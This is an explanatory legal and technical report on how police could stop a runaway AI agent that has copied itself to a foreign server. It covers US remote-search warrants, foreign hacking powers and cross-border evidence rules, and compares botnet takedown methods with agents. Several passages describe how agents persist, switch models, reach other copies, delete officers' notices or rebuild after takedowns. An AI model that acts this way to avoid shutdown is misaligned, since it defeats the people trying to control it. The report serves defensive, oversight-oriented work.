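The second copy of the Ohio agent runs on a rented server in Germany, where no American officer can unplug it. Investigators could try to reach it over the network or ask a company or police force there to act. Either way, they need a legal power that extends beyond the judge's area. Most such powers are meant for collecting evidence, and few let police switch anything off.

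### The federal rule on remote searches

Before December 2016, a federal judge could usually issue a search warrant only for property in the judge's own district, one of 94 in the United States, so investigators who didn't know where a computer was didn't know which judge could authorize a search. The Congressional Research Service's *Digital Searches and Seizures* describes a 2013 fraud case in which investigators asked Stephen Smith, a judge in Texas, for permission to search an unidentified computer remotely. Smith refused because the rules made no exception for a computer at an unknown location, and because the investigators hadn't explained how they would find the right one. If the target had faked an address, they could have searched an innocent person's computer.

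An amendment, Rule 41(b)(6), took effect on December 1, 2016, as the law firm King & Spalding reported. It lets a judge in any district where activities related to a crime may have occurred issue a remote search warrant, which allows investigators to search or copy data on a computer over a network. It applies in two situations:

- **Concealed location:** technology hides which district the computer is in.
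- **Five districts:** investigators are looking into computer damage under 18 U.S.C. 1030(a)(5), and the computers they want to search have suffered unauthorised damage and are in five or more districts.

Only federal officers and prosecutors can apply, so a local detective in Ohio would have to bring in an agency such as the FBI.

### Which of an agent's machines the rule covers

The German server's location isn't concealed, because its network address belongs to a known hosting company. It might be if the copy sent all its traffic through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The rule doesn't require that a person hide the location, so an agent's own decision to use Tor would probably count. A location isn't concealed merely because investigators haven't yet asked the internet provider for it.

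Investigators also need a technical way to reach the machine. In earlier cases, the FBI emailed suspects a link that installed software, which reported the computer's network address. An agent that opens every link in its inbox might be easier to catch this way than a person, unless it opens links in a sealed-off environment. Investigators may learn only after a search that the computer was abroad. The Congressional Research Service describes a bomb-threat case in which the FBI's software returned two addresses that suggested the suspect was in Tehran.

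The five-district provision covers computers that an agent has broken into, but not a machine whose owner runs the agent willingly, because nobody has damaged that machine without authorisation.

| Machines | Does the five-district provision apply? | What investigators can do instead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three clinics' systems in two states | No, because three computers can be in at most three districts | Ask the clinics for consent |
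| The Ohio desktop | No, because the operator installed the agent | Use an ordinary warrant for the house |
| The German server | No, because it is outside every US district and somebody rented it | Go through the host or the German authorities |
| 40 hacked computers in seven districts, each holding a copy | Yes, if the agent damaged them | No alternative needed, since one judge can consider them all |
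| 40 hacked computers in four districts | No | Apply for a warrant in each district |
| 40 computers in seven districts whose owners installed the agent | No | Apply for a warrant in each district |

Even if the agent had spread to 40 computers in seven districts, investigators would have to show damage. A prosecutor could argue that secretly installing an agent and changing the start-up settings impairs a computer's integrity, which the hacking law counts as damage. That argument would be weaker if the agent had only used a computer's spare processing power.

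If nobody wanted the agent to spread, there may again be no offence. Investigators could probably still get a warrant early in the case, as they could for the Ohio house.

### Notice to owners and the objections of 2016

After a remote search, officers must make reasonable efforts to give a copy of the warrant and a receipt to the person whose property they searched or whose data they copied. They can do this electronically if the method is reasonably likely to reach the person. Critics thought this duty was weaker than the one for a physical search. The judges' advisory committee replied that it had tried to match the two, since officers who search an empty house only have to leave the paperwork there. Officers can delay notice only if a statute allows it.

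Electronic notice is less dependable when an agent is involved, because the copy of the agent on a hacked computer may read and delete an officer's email before the owner sees it. The owner may also mistake an unexpected email from the FBI for a scam. A letter sent through the internet provider would be slower, but more likely to reach the owner.

The amendment was widely opposed, including by Google and the ACLU, a civil liberties group. The ACLU argued that only Congress could authorise the hacking of suspects and victims. CDT (2016), a digital rights group, objected that one warrant could affect many innocent people without describing each place to be searched, as the Fourth Amendment requires. It also warned that searches abroad would bypass the treaties countries use to request evidence from each other. In a Senate speech published by govinfo, an opponent said that hacking victims could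 now be hacked again by their own government.

The Justice Department answered that the amendment only settled which judge could consider a warrant application. Caldwell (2016) wrote for the department in *Rule 41 Changes Ensure a Judge May Consider Warrants* that the amendment allowed no search, at home or abroad, that wasn't already lawful. The advisory committee's draft note (U.S. Courts, 2015) likewise stated that investigators must still meet the constitutional requirements.

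That answer is correct about the text but understates the practical effect, because investigators could now get warrants that no judge could have issued before. The committee left the constitutional questions to later cases. Those may be slow to arrive, because only the government's lawyer appears when a judge considers a warrant, and courts can admit evidence that officers gathered in good faith without deciding whether the search was constitutional.

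With 40 copies of one agent, investigators could partly answer the objection about innocent owners by seeking a warrant that describes the agent program and the addresses it contacts, and limits the search to the agent's own files. Searching the rest of a hacked family computer would be much harder to justify.

### Whether a search warrant lets police delete the agent

Rule 41(b)(6) allows officers to search storage media and to "seize or copy" information. It doesn't mention deleting or disabling anything. Since at least 2021, federal judges have nevertheless signed warrants letting the FBI remove malicious software from other people's computers.

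The best argument that Rule 41 allows deletion comes from the word "seize". The rule lists seizing and copying as alternatives, so seizing ought to mean more than making a copy. An officer who seizes a gun takes it away from the person who had it, and copying a malicious file and then deleting the original has the same effect. The rule also permits warrants for property used in a crime, and the agent program on a hacked computer fits that description.

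Prosecutors can also cite *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), in which the Supreme Court defined a seizure of property as a meaningful interference with someone's possession of it. Federal agents had destroyed a trace of white powder by testing it for cocaine. The Court treated the loss as a seizure and found it reasonable. So a reasonable seizure can involve destroying property, at least when the amount is tiny and the material is probably illegal.

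The opposing argument is that a command to uninstall software changes a computer instead of taking something from it. The computer's owner is a victim who hasn't consented, and a mistake could destroy their data. The agent program may also be software that, unlike cocaine, is legal to own, such as OpenClaw. The Justice Department can't easily rely on the 2016 amendment for a new power to delete software after telling Congress that the amendment created no new powers. Caldwell did write that investigators might need multi-district warrants to "liberate computers infected with malware", but didn't explain whether that meant deleting the malware.

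The argument for deletion is strongest when a hacker has added one recognisable file that the owner never uses. An agent can be harder to separate from the rest of a computer because it may have altered the owner's programs or saved its files among the owner's, and another program may restart it after officers delete it. Suspending the agent would be less risky, but it looks less like "seizing information" because nothing leaves the computer. Prosecutors could reply that, under *Jacobsen*, blocking the use of a program also interferes with possession.

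No clear appellate ruling settles the question, and a signed warrant is weak evidence of the answer because the judge heard only one side. Investigators should therefore ask for explicit permission to disable or delete the agent and explain how they tested their method. They should copy the agent's files before disabling or deleting it, and they shouldn't assume that the permission also covers fixing the flaw that let the agent in.

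A civil order may be a safer basis for stopping an agent. Under 18 U.S.C. 1345, the attorney general can ask a federal court to stop certain frauds, and the court can take other action needed to prevent continuing and substantial injury. Unlike the search rule, the statute mentions prevention. But it doesn't cover extortion, so it might not fit the demands to the clinics.

### Countries that allow more

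Several countries have laws that let police hack computers, and some of these laws also let police change or block data. The table compares these laws with the US rule.

| Power | Threshold | Who approves | Can police alter data? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US remote search warrant, Rule 41(b)(6) | Probable cause, and a concealed location or damaged computers in five districts | A federal magistrate judge | Disputed |
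| Australian data disruption warrant | Reasonable suspicion of a relevant offence, generally one punishable by at least three years in prison, and disruption that is reasonably necessary and proportionate | An eligible judge or a nominated member of the Administrative Review Tribunal | Yes, to frustrate an offence |
| Dutch hacking power, article 126nba of the Code of Criminal Procedure | A serious offence and an urgent need; blocking data requires an offence punishable by at least eight years or one on a government list, which includes some computer crimes | A prosecutor, with an investigating judge's authorisation | Yes, police can make data inaccessible |
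| UK equipment interference warrant, Investigatory Powers Act 2016 | Necessary to prevent or detect serious crime, and proportionate | A chief constable or equivalent, then a judicial commissioner; in urgent cases the commissioner can review it afterwards | Only as part of obtaining information |
| German online search, section 100b of the Code of Criminal Procedure | Suspicion of a listed, especially serious offence that is also serious in the particular case, when other methods would be much harder or hopeless | A panel of regional court judges, or its presiding judge in an emergency | Only changes essential to collecting data, which police must reverse where technically possible |

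Australia's power fits a running agent best. According to Parliament of Australia (2026), officers can add, copy, delete or alter data to stop an offence, and can hide that they have done so. If the operator's server were in Australia, police with a warrant under this power could delete the agent without any argument about the meaning of "seize". They can act before getting a warrant only if there is an imminent risk of serious violence or substantial damage to property. They would still have to identify an offence, so an operator who never wanted the harm would present the same problem as in Ohio.

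Australian police have rarely used data disruption warrants. The Australian Federal Police obtained five between September 2021 and December 2024. INSLM, the official monitor of Australia's national security laws, found that tribunal members had issued all the special warrants it examined, including those for disruption. It called this "inappropriate and unsustainable" and recommended that retired judges issue them instead, with independent technical advice. The powers were due to expire in September 2026, but George Criminal Lawyers' *Federal government granted unprecedented access to your online accounts* reports that Parliament extended them to 2029.

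Dutch police can use their power only on a computer that a suspect uses. That covers a server rented by a willing operator, and prosecutors could argue that it also covers a stranger's computer that the suspect controls. The argument is weaker if the agent took over that computer without the suspect's knowledge.

UK police who only want to stop an agent probably need a power other than the 2016 Act's warrants, because those are for obtaining information. Section 93 of the Police Act 1997 lets a senior officer authorise interference with property to prevent or detect serious crime. If the property is a home or an office, a judicial commissioner normally has to approve the authorisation in advance.

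German police couldn't use an online search to delete the agent. They would rarely need to hack a rented server in Germany, because they can order the hosting company to hand over the disk. Each German state also has a police law for preventing danger, separate from the law on investigating crimes. It lets police act against the person responsible for a dangerous thing even if that person isn't at fault. A server attacking dental clinics could count as a dangerous thing without proof that the operator intended the attacks. But the clinics are in the United States, so German police might first need to establish that the danger falls within their responsibilities.

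### Logging in from the seized desktop

The Ohio desktop may still hold the password for the German server, but that doesn't give officers a right to use it. The main treaty on the subject is the Council of Europe's 2001 Budapest Convention on cybercrime. It had 82 parties by May 2026, according to CADE's *Papua New Guinea joins Budapest Convention on cybercrime* (2026). The United States and Germany are both parties.

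Article 19 requires countries to let investigators extend a search from one computer to another they can reach from it, but only within their own territory. Article 32 lets investigators access data stored in another member country if someone with lawful authority over the data voluntarily consents. If the Ohio operator rented the server and agrees, investigators can therefore log in and copy its files.

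The hosting company generally can't give this consent for its customer. The committee that oversees the convention explained in a 2014 guidance note that service providers usually hold their users' data without controlling it.

Article 32 covers access to data and doesn't mention shutting anything down. However, the operator can personally switch off a rented server, because customers are entitled to do so. Investigators could watch the operator save a snapshot and then stop the server, which is safer than having an officer type the commands. Investigators must not pressure the operator, because consent under the treaty has to be voluntary.

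### Getting records from a company abroad

If the operator refuses, the fastest route depends on who owns the hosting company. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a provider within reach of US courts must hand over data it controls, even if it is stored abroad. A US warrant is therefore enough if an American cloud company runs the German server, but it has no practical force if the host is a German company with no American business.

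The CLOUD Act also lets the United States make agreements under which each country's authorities can send orders directly to the other's companies. An agreement with the UK took effect in October 2022, and one with Australia started on January 31, 2024, according to an Australian parliamentary committee (PJCIS, 2026). Neither agreement covers Germany.

European countries have had a faster system among themselves since August 18, 2026, when the EU's e-Evidence rules began to apply (Judge-Raza 2026, *EU e-Evidence*). Authorities in one member state can send binding orders directly to a provider in another, requiring it to preserve or produce data. Providers have ten days to produce the data, or eight hours in an emergency (Handsche 2026, *A Prosecutor in Another Country Wants Your Data in 8 Hours*). An emergency requires an imminent threat to someone's life or safety, including one caused by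 an attack on critical infrastructure. The ten-day limit would probably apply to the clinics' case.

American police can't issue these orders. The Irish Times' *New EU rules on sharing of digital evidence put Ireland at centre* (2026) describes the direct route as one for authorities in EU member states. If the agent had also attacked a clinic in France, French authorities could send an order to the German host as part of their own investigation. They could then share what they found with American police, subject to French law.

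European police investigating an agent that uses an American model can send an order to the provider's representative in the EU. But US law generally bars American providers from giving the contents of communications to a foreign government that has no CLOUD Act agreement with the US. The EU's e-Evidence rules include a procedure for such conflicts, which could take much longer than the ten days normally allowed for answering an order.

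### Treaties that don't yet help

The Budapest Convention's Second Additional Protocol would let investigators ask a foreign provider directly for a customer's details and would speed up cooperation in emergencies. The Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention* lists 52 signatories but only four ratifications, the latest by Costa Rica in April 2026. The protocol needs five to take effect. The United States and Germany have signed but not ratified it, so it wouldn't apply between them even if another country became the fifth to ratify. Its emergency procedures cover only risks to people's lives or safety.

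The UN Convention against Cybercrime is further from being useful. It needs 40 ratifications to take effect. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, reported on December 4 that 96 countries had signed it and three had ratified it. The United States hasn't signed. The Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank, in *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit*, lists the three ratifying countries as Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, and gives June 1 as the date Germany signed.

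Governments are already discussing an addition to the UN convention. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, report that Russia has proposed an offence covering the criminal use of AI and wider electronic surveillance powers. They argue that the convention can already apply to crimes involving AI and that governments should first show what it doesn't cover. It may not cover operators who intended no harm, but a new offence of using AI criminally might not cover them either, because it could require the same intent as existing crimes.

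### The fastest lawful route to the German server

If a German company with no American business owns the server, investigators should ask it to suspend the server at once to stop the copy, rather than wait for a treaty request. Most hosting contracts forbid attacks on other computers. Suspending a server also doesn't give a foreign government any personal data, so the company may agree to it while refusing to hand over the disk.

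| When | Step | Legal basis | Time limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First minutes | If willing, the operator saves a snapshot and shuts down the server while investigators watch. | The operator's rights as a customer; consent under Article 32 if investigators copy data | None |
| First hour | The FBI sends the company the attack times and addresses, and asks it to suspend the server and keep the disk. | The company's contract with its customer | None, and the company can refuse |
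| First hour, in parallel | The US contact point in the convention's round-the-clock network asks its German counterpart to have the data preserved. | Budapest Convention, Articles 29 and 35 | Germany must act quickly, with no fixed number of hours; preservation lasts at least 60 days |
| Same day or later | If the company refuses to suspend the server, German police decide whether to order it offline. | State law on preventing danger, or German criminal procedure | No fixed limit for a decision |
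| Before day 60 | The Justice Department formally requests the disk. | The US–German mutual legal assistance treaty | Preservation continues while Germany considers the request |

The copy could therefore be offline within an hour, but the evidence takes far longer to arrive. The Budapest Convention's committee found in 2014 that countries usually took 6 to 24 months to answer formal requests for legal assistance. German police could shorten the wait by opening their own investigation and sharing what they find.

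Investigators can prepare most of this before they enter the house. If monitoring of the operator's internet line has shown regular connections to the server, they can contact the German authorities a day earlier and agree on a time for the suspension. If they learn of the server only from the seized desktop, the copy may keep running for hours or days. Meanwhile, besides changing their passwords and repairing the flaws, the clinics could block the server's address, but the block would help only until the agent found another way to connect.

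## What botnet takedowns did and how far their methods carry over

The Ohio agent has one known copy abroad, and a single hosting company can stop it. If an agent had spread to hundreds of strangers' computers, police couldn't deal with them one at a time. The closest thing they have done is to take down botnets, which are sets of hacked computers that take orders from one controller, usually without their owners' knowledge. Investigators have cut thousands of these computers off from their controller at once, and sometimes removed the malicious software (malware) from them, without entering anyone's house.

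In most botnets, the malware on each computer regularly contacts a command server for orders. A takedown either breaks that contact or uses it.

### Seizing the command servers

Investigators find the command servers by studying the malware and recording which addresses it contacts. They identify the company that hosts each server and get a warrant, or ask police abroad to act. They then copy the servers and take them offline, preferably all at the same time, because a controller with one working server can use it to send the infected machines a new list of servers.

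In March 2026, US military investigators used seizure warrants against the domain names and virtual servers behind four botnets, Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad, which knocked victims offline by flooding them with traffic. The botnets had infected more than three million devices, mostly internet-connected ones such as webcams, video recorders and routers, according to the Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*. Canadian and German police acted against the operators at the same time.

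How much cutting malware off from its server achieves depends on what the malware does without it. Cryptolocker, which locked people's files and demanded a ransom, couldn't lock files on newly infected computers after investigators cut it off in 2014. Coreflood, which recorded what people typed in order to steal from their bank accounts, kept running and collecting data when its servers didn't respond.

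### Redirecting domain names to a sinkhole

Malware often looks for its command server by domain name, so that the controller can move the server without updating every infected machine. Investigators can use this against the botnet:

1. They extract the domain names from the malware.
2. They get a court order or warrant for those names, and the companies that manage the names point them to a new address.
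3. Infected machines that look up a name now reach a sinkhole, a server run by investigators that receives the malicious traffic so that they can count it and cut it off.
4. The sinkhole records each machine's network address and the time.
5. Internet providers use those records to warn the owners.

The malware stays on the machine, possibly for years if the owner ignores the warning. While it remains, it may start receiving commands again if investigators lose control of the domain names.

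Recent operations have combined seizing domains with removing malware. In November 2026, police acted against Gootloader, which spread through hacked websites and gave ransomware gangs a way into victims' computers. The Dutch police's *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (2026) lists 218 seized domain names and 681 disinfected websites. The Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) reports that the malware had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018.

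### Misleading a peer-to-peer network

Some botnets have no central server to seize. Their machines pass orders to one another, which engineers call a peer-to-peer network.

On August 31, the security company CrowdStrike broke up Sality, a botnet that began as a virus in 2003 (Martin, 2026, *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*). Each infected machine kept a list of "super peers", publicly reachable machines that passed on information. CrowdStrike's researchers took the malware apart to learn how it updated this list, then fed false entries into it. The infected machines lost contact with each other and with the operator, so they could no longer receive commands or download new malware. Authorities also seized domain names that the machines could have used as a backup. A CrowdStrike researcher called it the company's most complex botnet takeover.

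Gameover Zeus, a botnet that stole banking passwords, was peer-to-peer but also had some central servers. The Lincoln Daily News reported that Ukrainian authorities seized and copied command servers in Kyiv and Donetsk on May 7, 2014. Later that month, investigators took over the network so that infected machines communicated only with substitute servers.

### Sending a stop or uninstall command

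Investigators who control a channel from which malware accepts commands can send their own. They first did this in the United States in 2011, against the Coreflood botnet, because taking its servers offline would not have stopped the malware from stealing passwords. When an infected computer requested instructions, a government server replied with a command that temporarily stopped the malware. Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011) explains that this worked because Coreflood was old and, unlike many newer botnets, didn't check who had sent a command. Owners of infected computers could opt out.

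Ten years later, police used the update system of Emotet, a botnet that installed other criminals' malware. About every fifteen minutes, an infected computer tried to contact each server on a list. Foreign police gained access to servers higher up in the network and replaced an Emotet update with their own file. The FBI's *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2021) explains that this file changed the malware's encryption keys and replaced the servers on its list with police servers. The police servers did not connect infected computers to the rest of the botnet, and they recorded network addresses but not the contents of people's computers.

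Other operations have deleted the malware itself, in roughly these steps:

1. **Find a command the malware already accepts.** The French security company Sekoia found that PlugX, which Chinese state-backed hackers used for spying, could delete itself on command.
2. **Limit the command to the malware.** In 2021, the FBI removed web shells, small programs that gave hackers a back door into Microsoft Exchange email servers. Its command identified each web shell by its unique file path and deleted nothing else.
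3. **Test it.** Before using the PlugX command, the FBI confirmed that it worked and didn't affect the computer's legitimate functions, according to the Justice Department.
4. **Get a warrant and renew it.** The PlugX operation needed nine warrants between August 2024 and January 2025.
5. **Tell the owners.** The FBI emailed owners of the Exchange servers when it could find their addresses, and otherwise asked their internet providers to pass on the notice.

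Even a successful deletion leaves problems behind. The Justice Department warned that the Exchange operation didn't repair the flaws that had let the hackers in, and didn't look for anything else they had installed.

### Injunctions and warrants

The Coreflood and Gameover Zeus takedowns came before the 2016 rule on remote searches, and civil injunctions were central to both. The Justice Department's *Department of Justice Takes Action to Disable International Botnet* describes the Coreflood complaint, which accused 13 unnamed "John Doe" defendants of wire fraud, bank fraud and illegal interception of communications. The judge granted a temporary restraining order that let the government send the stop command to infected computers. A preliminary injunction then let the FBI and the US Marshals Service continue the operation.

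An injunction suits botnet takedowns because its purpose is to prevent further harm, and the government can get one before it knows the defendants' names. But in the botnet cases the government had to allege fraud and illegal interception, which require someone to have acted deliberately. If nobody meant an AI agent to do harm, there may be no such person to sue.

More recent operations have relied on search warrants. The Emotet warrant let investigators "seize or copy" information, including encryption keys and server lists, but barred other changes to how the computers worked. The police file replaced those keys and lists, so the FBI was treating a change to the malware's settings as a seizure, which is the disputed reading of the search rule. The FBI also told the judge that it was requesting the warrant only out of caution, because foreign police had put the file in place.

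### What the operations achieved

| Operation | Main legal basis | Method | Machines | Afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coreflood, 2011 | Civil restraining order and injunction, with criminal warrants for servers and domains | Investigators seized five servers and 29 domains, then sent a stop command | Over 2 million in nearly ten years | The US part of the botnet shrank by nearly 90% |
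| Gameover Zeus, 2014 | Civil and criminal court orders | Substitute servers took over a peer-to-peer network | 500,000 to 1 million | Nearly all active machines lost contact with the criminals, but infections fell by only 31% in the first weeks |
| Emotet, 2021 | Remote search warrants in the US | A police file replaced a malware update | 1.6 million worldwide, over 45,000 in the US | It returned after ten months |
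| Exchange web shells, 2021 | Federal warrant | The FBI copied and deleted each web shell | Hundreds | Owners still had to repair the flaws |
| Qakbot, 2023 | Court orders | FBI servers sent an uninstaller | Over 700,000 identified | Officials wouldn't say whether they had arrested anyone |
| PlugX, 2024–25 | Nine warrants in the US | The malware deleted itself on command | About 4,258 US computers and networks | The FBI kept investigating the hackers |
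| Four device botnets, March 2026 | Seizure warrants | Investigators seized domains and servers | Over 3 million | Canadian police arrested an alleged operator in May |
| Sality, August 2026 | Domain seizures, alongside the peer-to-peer operation | CrowdStrike sent false lists of peers | Over 15,000 | The operator is unidentified and free |

The machine counts aren't comparable. Qakbot's 700,000 came from the criminals' own database, which, according to Shadowserver's *Qakbot Historical Bot Infections Special Report* (2023), covered infections over four years. Many of those computers had probably been cleaned or discarded by the time the FBI acted. KrebsOnSecurity (2023) reported that investigators removed Qakbot from tens of thousands of machines.

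Network addresses are an even less reliable guide to the number of infected machines. Europol linked more than 11 million addresses to the Sality botnet (*Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices*, The Brussels Times, 2026), but it had at most about a million machines at its peak and little more than 15,000 when investigators broke it up. Addresses change, and several computers can share one. This may partly explain why the PlugX clean-up in ten countries sent 59,475 deletion commands to only 5,539 addresses (*Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation*, Infosecurity Magazine).

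The difference between Coreflood's 90% drop and Gameover Zeus's 31% is more informative. Both figures rely on signals that infected machines sent to the government's servers, however, so a machine that stayed switched off would look clean. The Justice Department's *Coordinated Law Enforcement Action Leads to Massive Reduction in Size* gives two reasons for Coreflood's decline. The stopped malware could no longer update itself to avoid antivirus programs, and the FBI and internet providers tracked down victims, who then cleaned their machines. One hospital network had Coreflood on about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers. Because the malware had stopped, the network's staff could investigate and repair the damage without rushing to prevent further theft.

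The Justice Department's *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption* reported that nearly all active machines infected with Gameover Zeus were communicating only with the substitute server. Cutting the machines off took days, but most still had the malware on them, and removing it depended on hundreds of thousands of owners.

Police files can also spread slowly. In the first three and a half weeks of the Emotet operation, about 2,000 US computers received the police file, compared with more than 45,000 that investigators had identified as infected. That is less than 5%, or about 0.2% a day. Some of the others may already have been clean, and a computer had to be on and in contact with the right server to get the file. The slow pace was tolerable because police already controlled much of Emotet's network. If an agent were making new copies of itself,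 removal at that pace could not keep up.

### Why botnets come back

Emotet is the best-documented case of a botnet returning after a takedown. Paganini (2021), in *Operation Reacharound*, reports that investigators took over at least 700 of its servers. On November 14, 2021, researchers at cyber.wtf (2021) saw another botnet, TrickBot, installing what looked like a newly built version of Emotet. Because they knew police had taken Emotet down, they checked by hand, and they concluded with high confidence that it was back.

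TrickBot had survived an attempt to disrupt it in October 2020, according to Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues. So Emotet's operators could use computers that somebody else had already hacked instead of finding new victims one email at a time. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* reports that Emotet's return followed a mass removal of the malware, which suggests that even thorough cleaning isn't enough if the operators are free and have allies with a working botnet.

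Police also had to act more than once against StealC, malware that steals passwords, in June 2026 (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'27 million stolen login credentials have been recovered'*) and again in November (Otto, 2026, *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*). The Chinese hacking group Flax Typhoon tried to stop the FBI during its operation against the group's botnet of more than 200,000 consumer devices, but failed, according to the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People’s Republic of China*.

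Arrests may help more than further server seizures. KrebsOnSecurity reported that Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old man in May 2026 on suspicion of building and running the KimWolf botnet, two months after investigators seized its servers. It's too early to know whether the arrest will keep the botnet from returning.

An agent might be able to rebuild after a takedown without its operator. If Emotet's operators had all been in prison, the cut-off malware couldn't have found or rented a new server. A surviving copy of a capable agent might be able to, so arresting the operator would be less reassuring.

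### How an agent differs from a botnet program

| Feature | Typical botnet program | Agent | Effect on a takedown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What keeps it active | Orders from a controller, plus some built-in functions | A task, scheduled jobs and a model, perhaps all on one machine | Cutting off the controller may change nothing |
| What the machines share | Command servers, domain names or lists of peers | Perhaps a model account, a message channel or a payment account, but perhaps nothing | Investigators have to find the shared part, if there is one |
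| What happens when a connection fails | It tries fallbacks that its programmer wrote | The model decides what to try next | Investigators can't find every fallback by reading the code |
| The software | Much the same on every machine | Different versions, folders, tools and file names | One uninstall command may miss copies or delete the wrong files |
| The machine's owner | Usually a victim who doesn't know about it | A victim, or an operator who installed it on purpose | Police may lack authority to remove it remotely |

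Whether the agent can continue without outside help matters most. A botnet program that has lost its controller can keep running its built-in functions, as Coreflood did, but it can't choose a new target or write a new demand. The Ohio agent can do both with the model on the desktop, so blocking the operator's messages wouldn't stop it from attacking the clinics.

An agent that uses only a provider's model is more like Cryptolocker, which couldn't encrypt files without its command server. The model provider fills the same role as that server, but is much easier for police to deal with than a criminal's hosting company. The provider has a legal department, knows which customer is paying, and probably doesn't want the business.

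A provider could even send something like the Coreflood stop command. The agent program carries out requests it finds in the model's text, so the provider could, in principle, send back a request to run a command that ends the program. Closing the account only produces an error, after which the program may switch to another model. A stop request would end the program before it could switch. But the company would be running commands on its customer's computer at the request of police, which should require a court order at least as specific as the ones for botnets. The stop request wouldn't work if the operator had to approve commands, the program ran commands in a sealed-off environment, or a watchdog restarted the program. Police would need to test the request on the same version of the agent program first.

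### Other parts that several copies might share

Copies of an agent may take instructions from the same chat account. If the messaging company closes that account, the copies lose contact with the operator and perhaps with each other. If police control the account, it could work as a sinkhole, exposing the copies when they check for messages. But only the messaging company would see their network addresses, so police would need its records too.

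OpenAI's agents shared a message board during the Hugging Face attack. An investigator who controlled such a board could have watched the agents divide the work and might have found most of them in one place. Police could also post an order to stop, but the agents might ignore it.

The Sality method has the same weakness. A false list of peers had a predictable effect on Sality because every machine ran code the researchers had studied. An agent that lost its peers could look for them through email or a public website. It might be easier to fool, because a well-written false message could persuade it that its job was finished. But an agent may not react the same way twice, so a message that stopped one copy in a test might make another start deleting files.

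Freezing a payment account works more slowly. It can stop clinics' money from reaching the operator and may eventually shut down a rented server if the rent goes unpaid, but an agent running on a home desktop doesn't depend on a rented server.

Agents may also share a route to the internet. *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the FBI and Google took down NetNut, a proxy network that criminals had used. If all the copies of an agent sent their traffic through one such network, a takedown would interrupt them all at once. The copies could then connect directly, but that would show investigators where they were.

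### Uninstalling an agent from many machines

The Cline attack is the closest an agent has come to the situation in the botnet cases. It installed the same program, OpenClaw, on thousands of systems without their owners' consent, so the owners were victims. If investigators could show damage in at least five districts, they could ask one judge for a warrant, as they did for Emotet.

The removal command would still be harder to write than the one for the Exchange servers. The servers' owners had not installed those web shells, and each shell had a unique path. Many people install OpenClaw on purpose, and it keeps its files in the same hidden folder whether the owner or an attacker installed it. A command to delete that folder would also delete agents that people wanted, along with the agents' memory files and perhaps their work. Investigators would need another sign of the attack, such as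 the installation time or a setting the attackers had added, and would have to check for it on every machine before deleting anything.

Police would also need a way to access the agent. The FBI sent its commands to Qakbot, PlugX and the web shells through channels that the hackers had built. An agent that the attackers never meant to control remotely may have no such channel. Some OpenClaw control pages are open to the internet, and a warrant might allow police to use one, but they would be unable to reach many installations behind home routers. They would then have to rely on internet providers to contact the owners, and on the owners to remove the agent, which is the slow part of every botnet operation.

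An agent that has been running for a while may have left more to remove than its own program. The PlugX command could delete the malware's files because PlugX followed a fixed design. Courthouse News reported that the command made PlugX delete the files it had created, stop running and then delete itself. An agent doesn't follow a fixed design, so two identical copies could leave quite different things on two computers within a week. It would be safer to end the agent program, disable whatever restarts it, and leave the rest to the owner and an expert.

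If an owner runs an agent willingly, their computer doesn't need rescuing, and the damage rule for remote searches doesn't cover it. When the government sent Coreflood its stop command, it could assume hardly anyone would opt out. But if it sent one to every computer running a popular agent program, thousands of people might reasonably object.

### Which methods suit which arrangement

| Arrangement | Seizing a central server | Redirecting domain names | Misleading peers | Stop or uninstall command |
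| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Program on a local machine, provider's model | Closing the provider account has a similar effect, unless the agent has another model | Can protect victims from a website the agent runs, but doesn't stop the agent | Has no use against a single copy | Possible in theory through the provider, but seizing the machine is more reliable |
| Program on a local machine, open-weight model | Fails, because the agent needs no outside server | Same as above | Has no use against a single copy | Usually fails, because police have no channel that the program must obey |
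| Program on a rented cloud server | Works well, because the host can suspend the server | Adds little once the server is off | Has no use against a single copy | Unnecessary if the host cooperates |
| Several copies in different places | Works on copies that share a host or a model account | Works if the copies fetch instructions from a domain that the operator or agent controls | Might work if the copies find each other through a list, but with unpredictable results | Works best on hacked machines with identical installations |

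Redirecting a model provider's own domain name isn't realistic. It would cause an outage for millions of other customers, and an agent program that makes encrypted connections would normally detect that it had reached the wrong server and refuse to continue. The provider can cut off the agent's access by closing one account.

### How useful the comparison is

Botnet takedowns are a good guide to stopping agents that depend on companies. Many of today's agents use a provider's model, take orders through a commercial chat app and may run on a rented server. An ordinary person setting up an agent picks whatever is cheap and popular, whereas a botnet's controller chooses servers that are hard for police to reach. The companies can often act within minutes. Police already have the contacts they would need, since the same hosting companies, internet providers and groups such as Shadowserver help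 with botnets.

The comparison is weakest for an agent with a local model, because botnet takedowns mostly work by separating a program from the person who controls it, and this agent can keep running without that person. It may also respond to the takedown in a way nobody has tested, and its owner may want it back. Sality's operator had more than twenty years to prepare for a takedown, but the infected machines still could not diagnose the problem once their peer lists were wrong, whereas a capable agent might be able to.

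For now, the first description probably fits more agents than the second, though that could change quickly as small models improve. Police shouldn't assume which description fits an agent until they have examined a copy, since some, like the Ohio agent, fit both.

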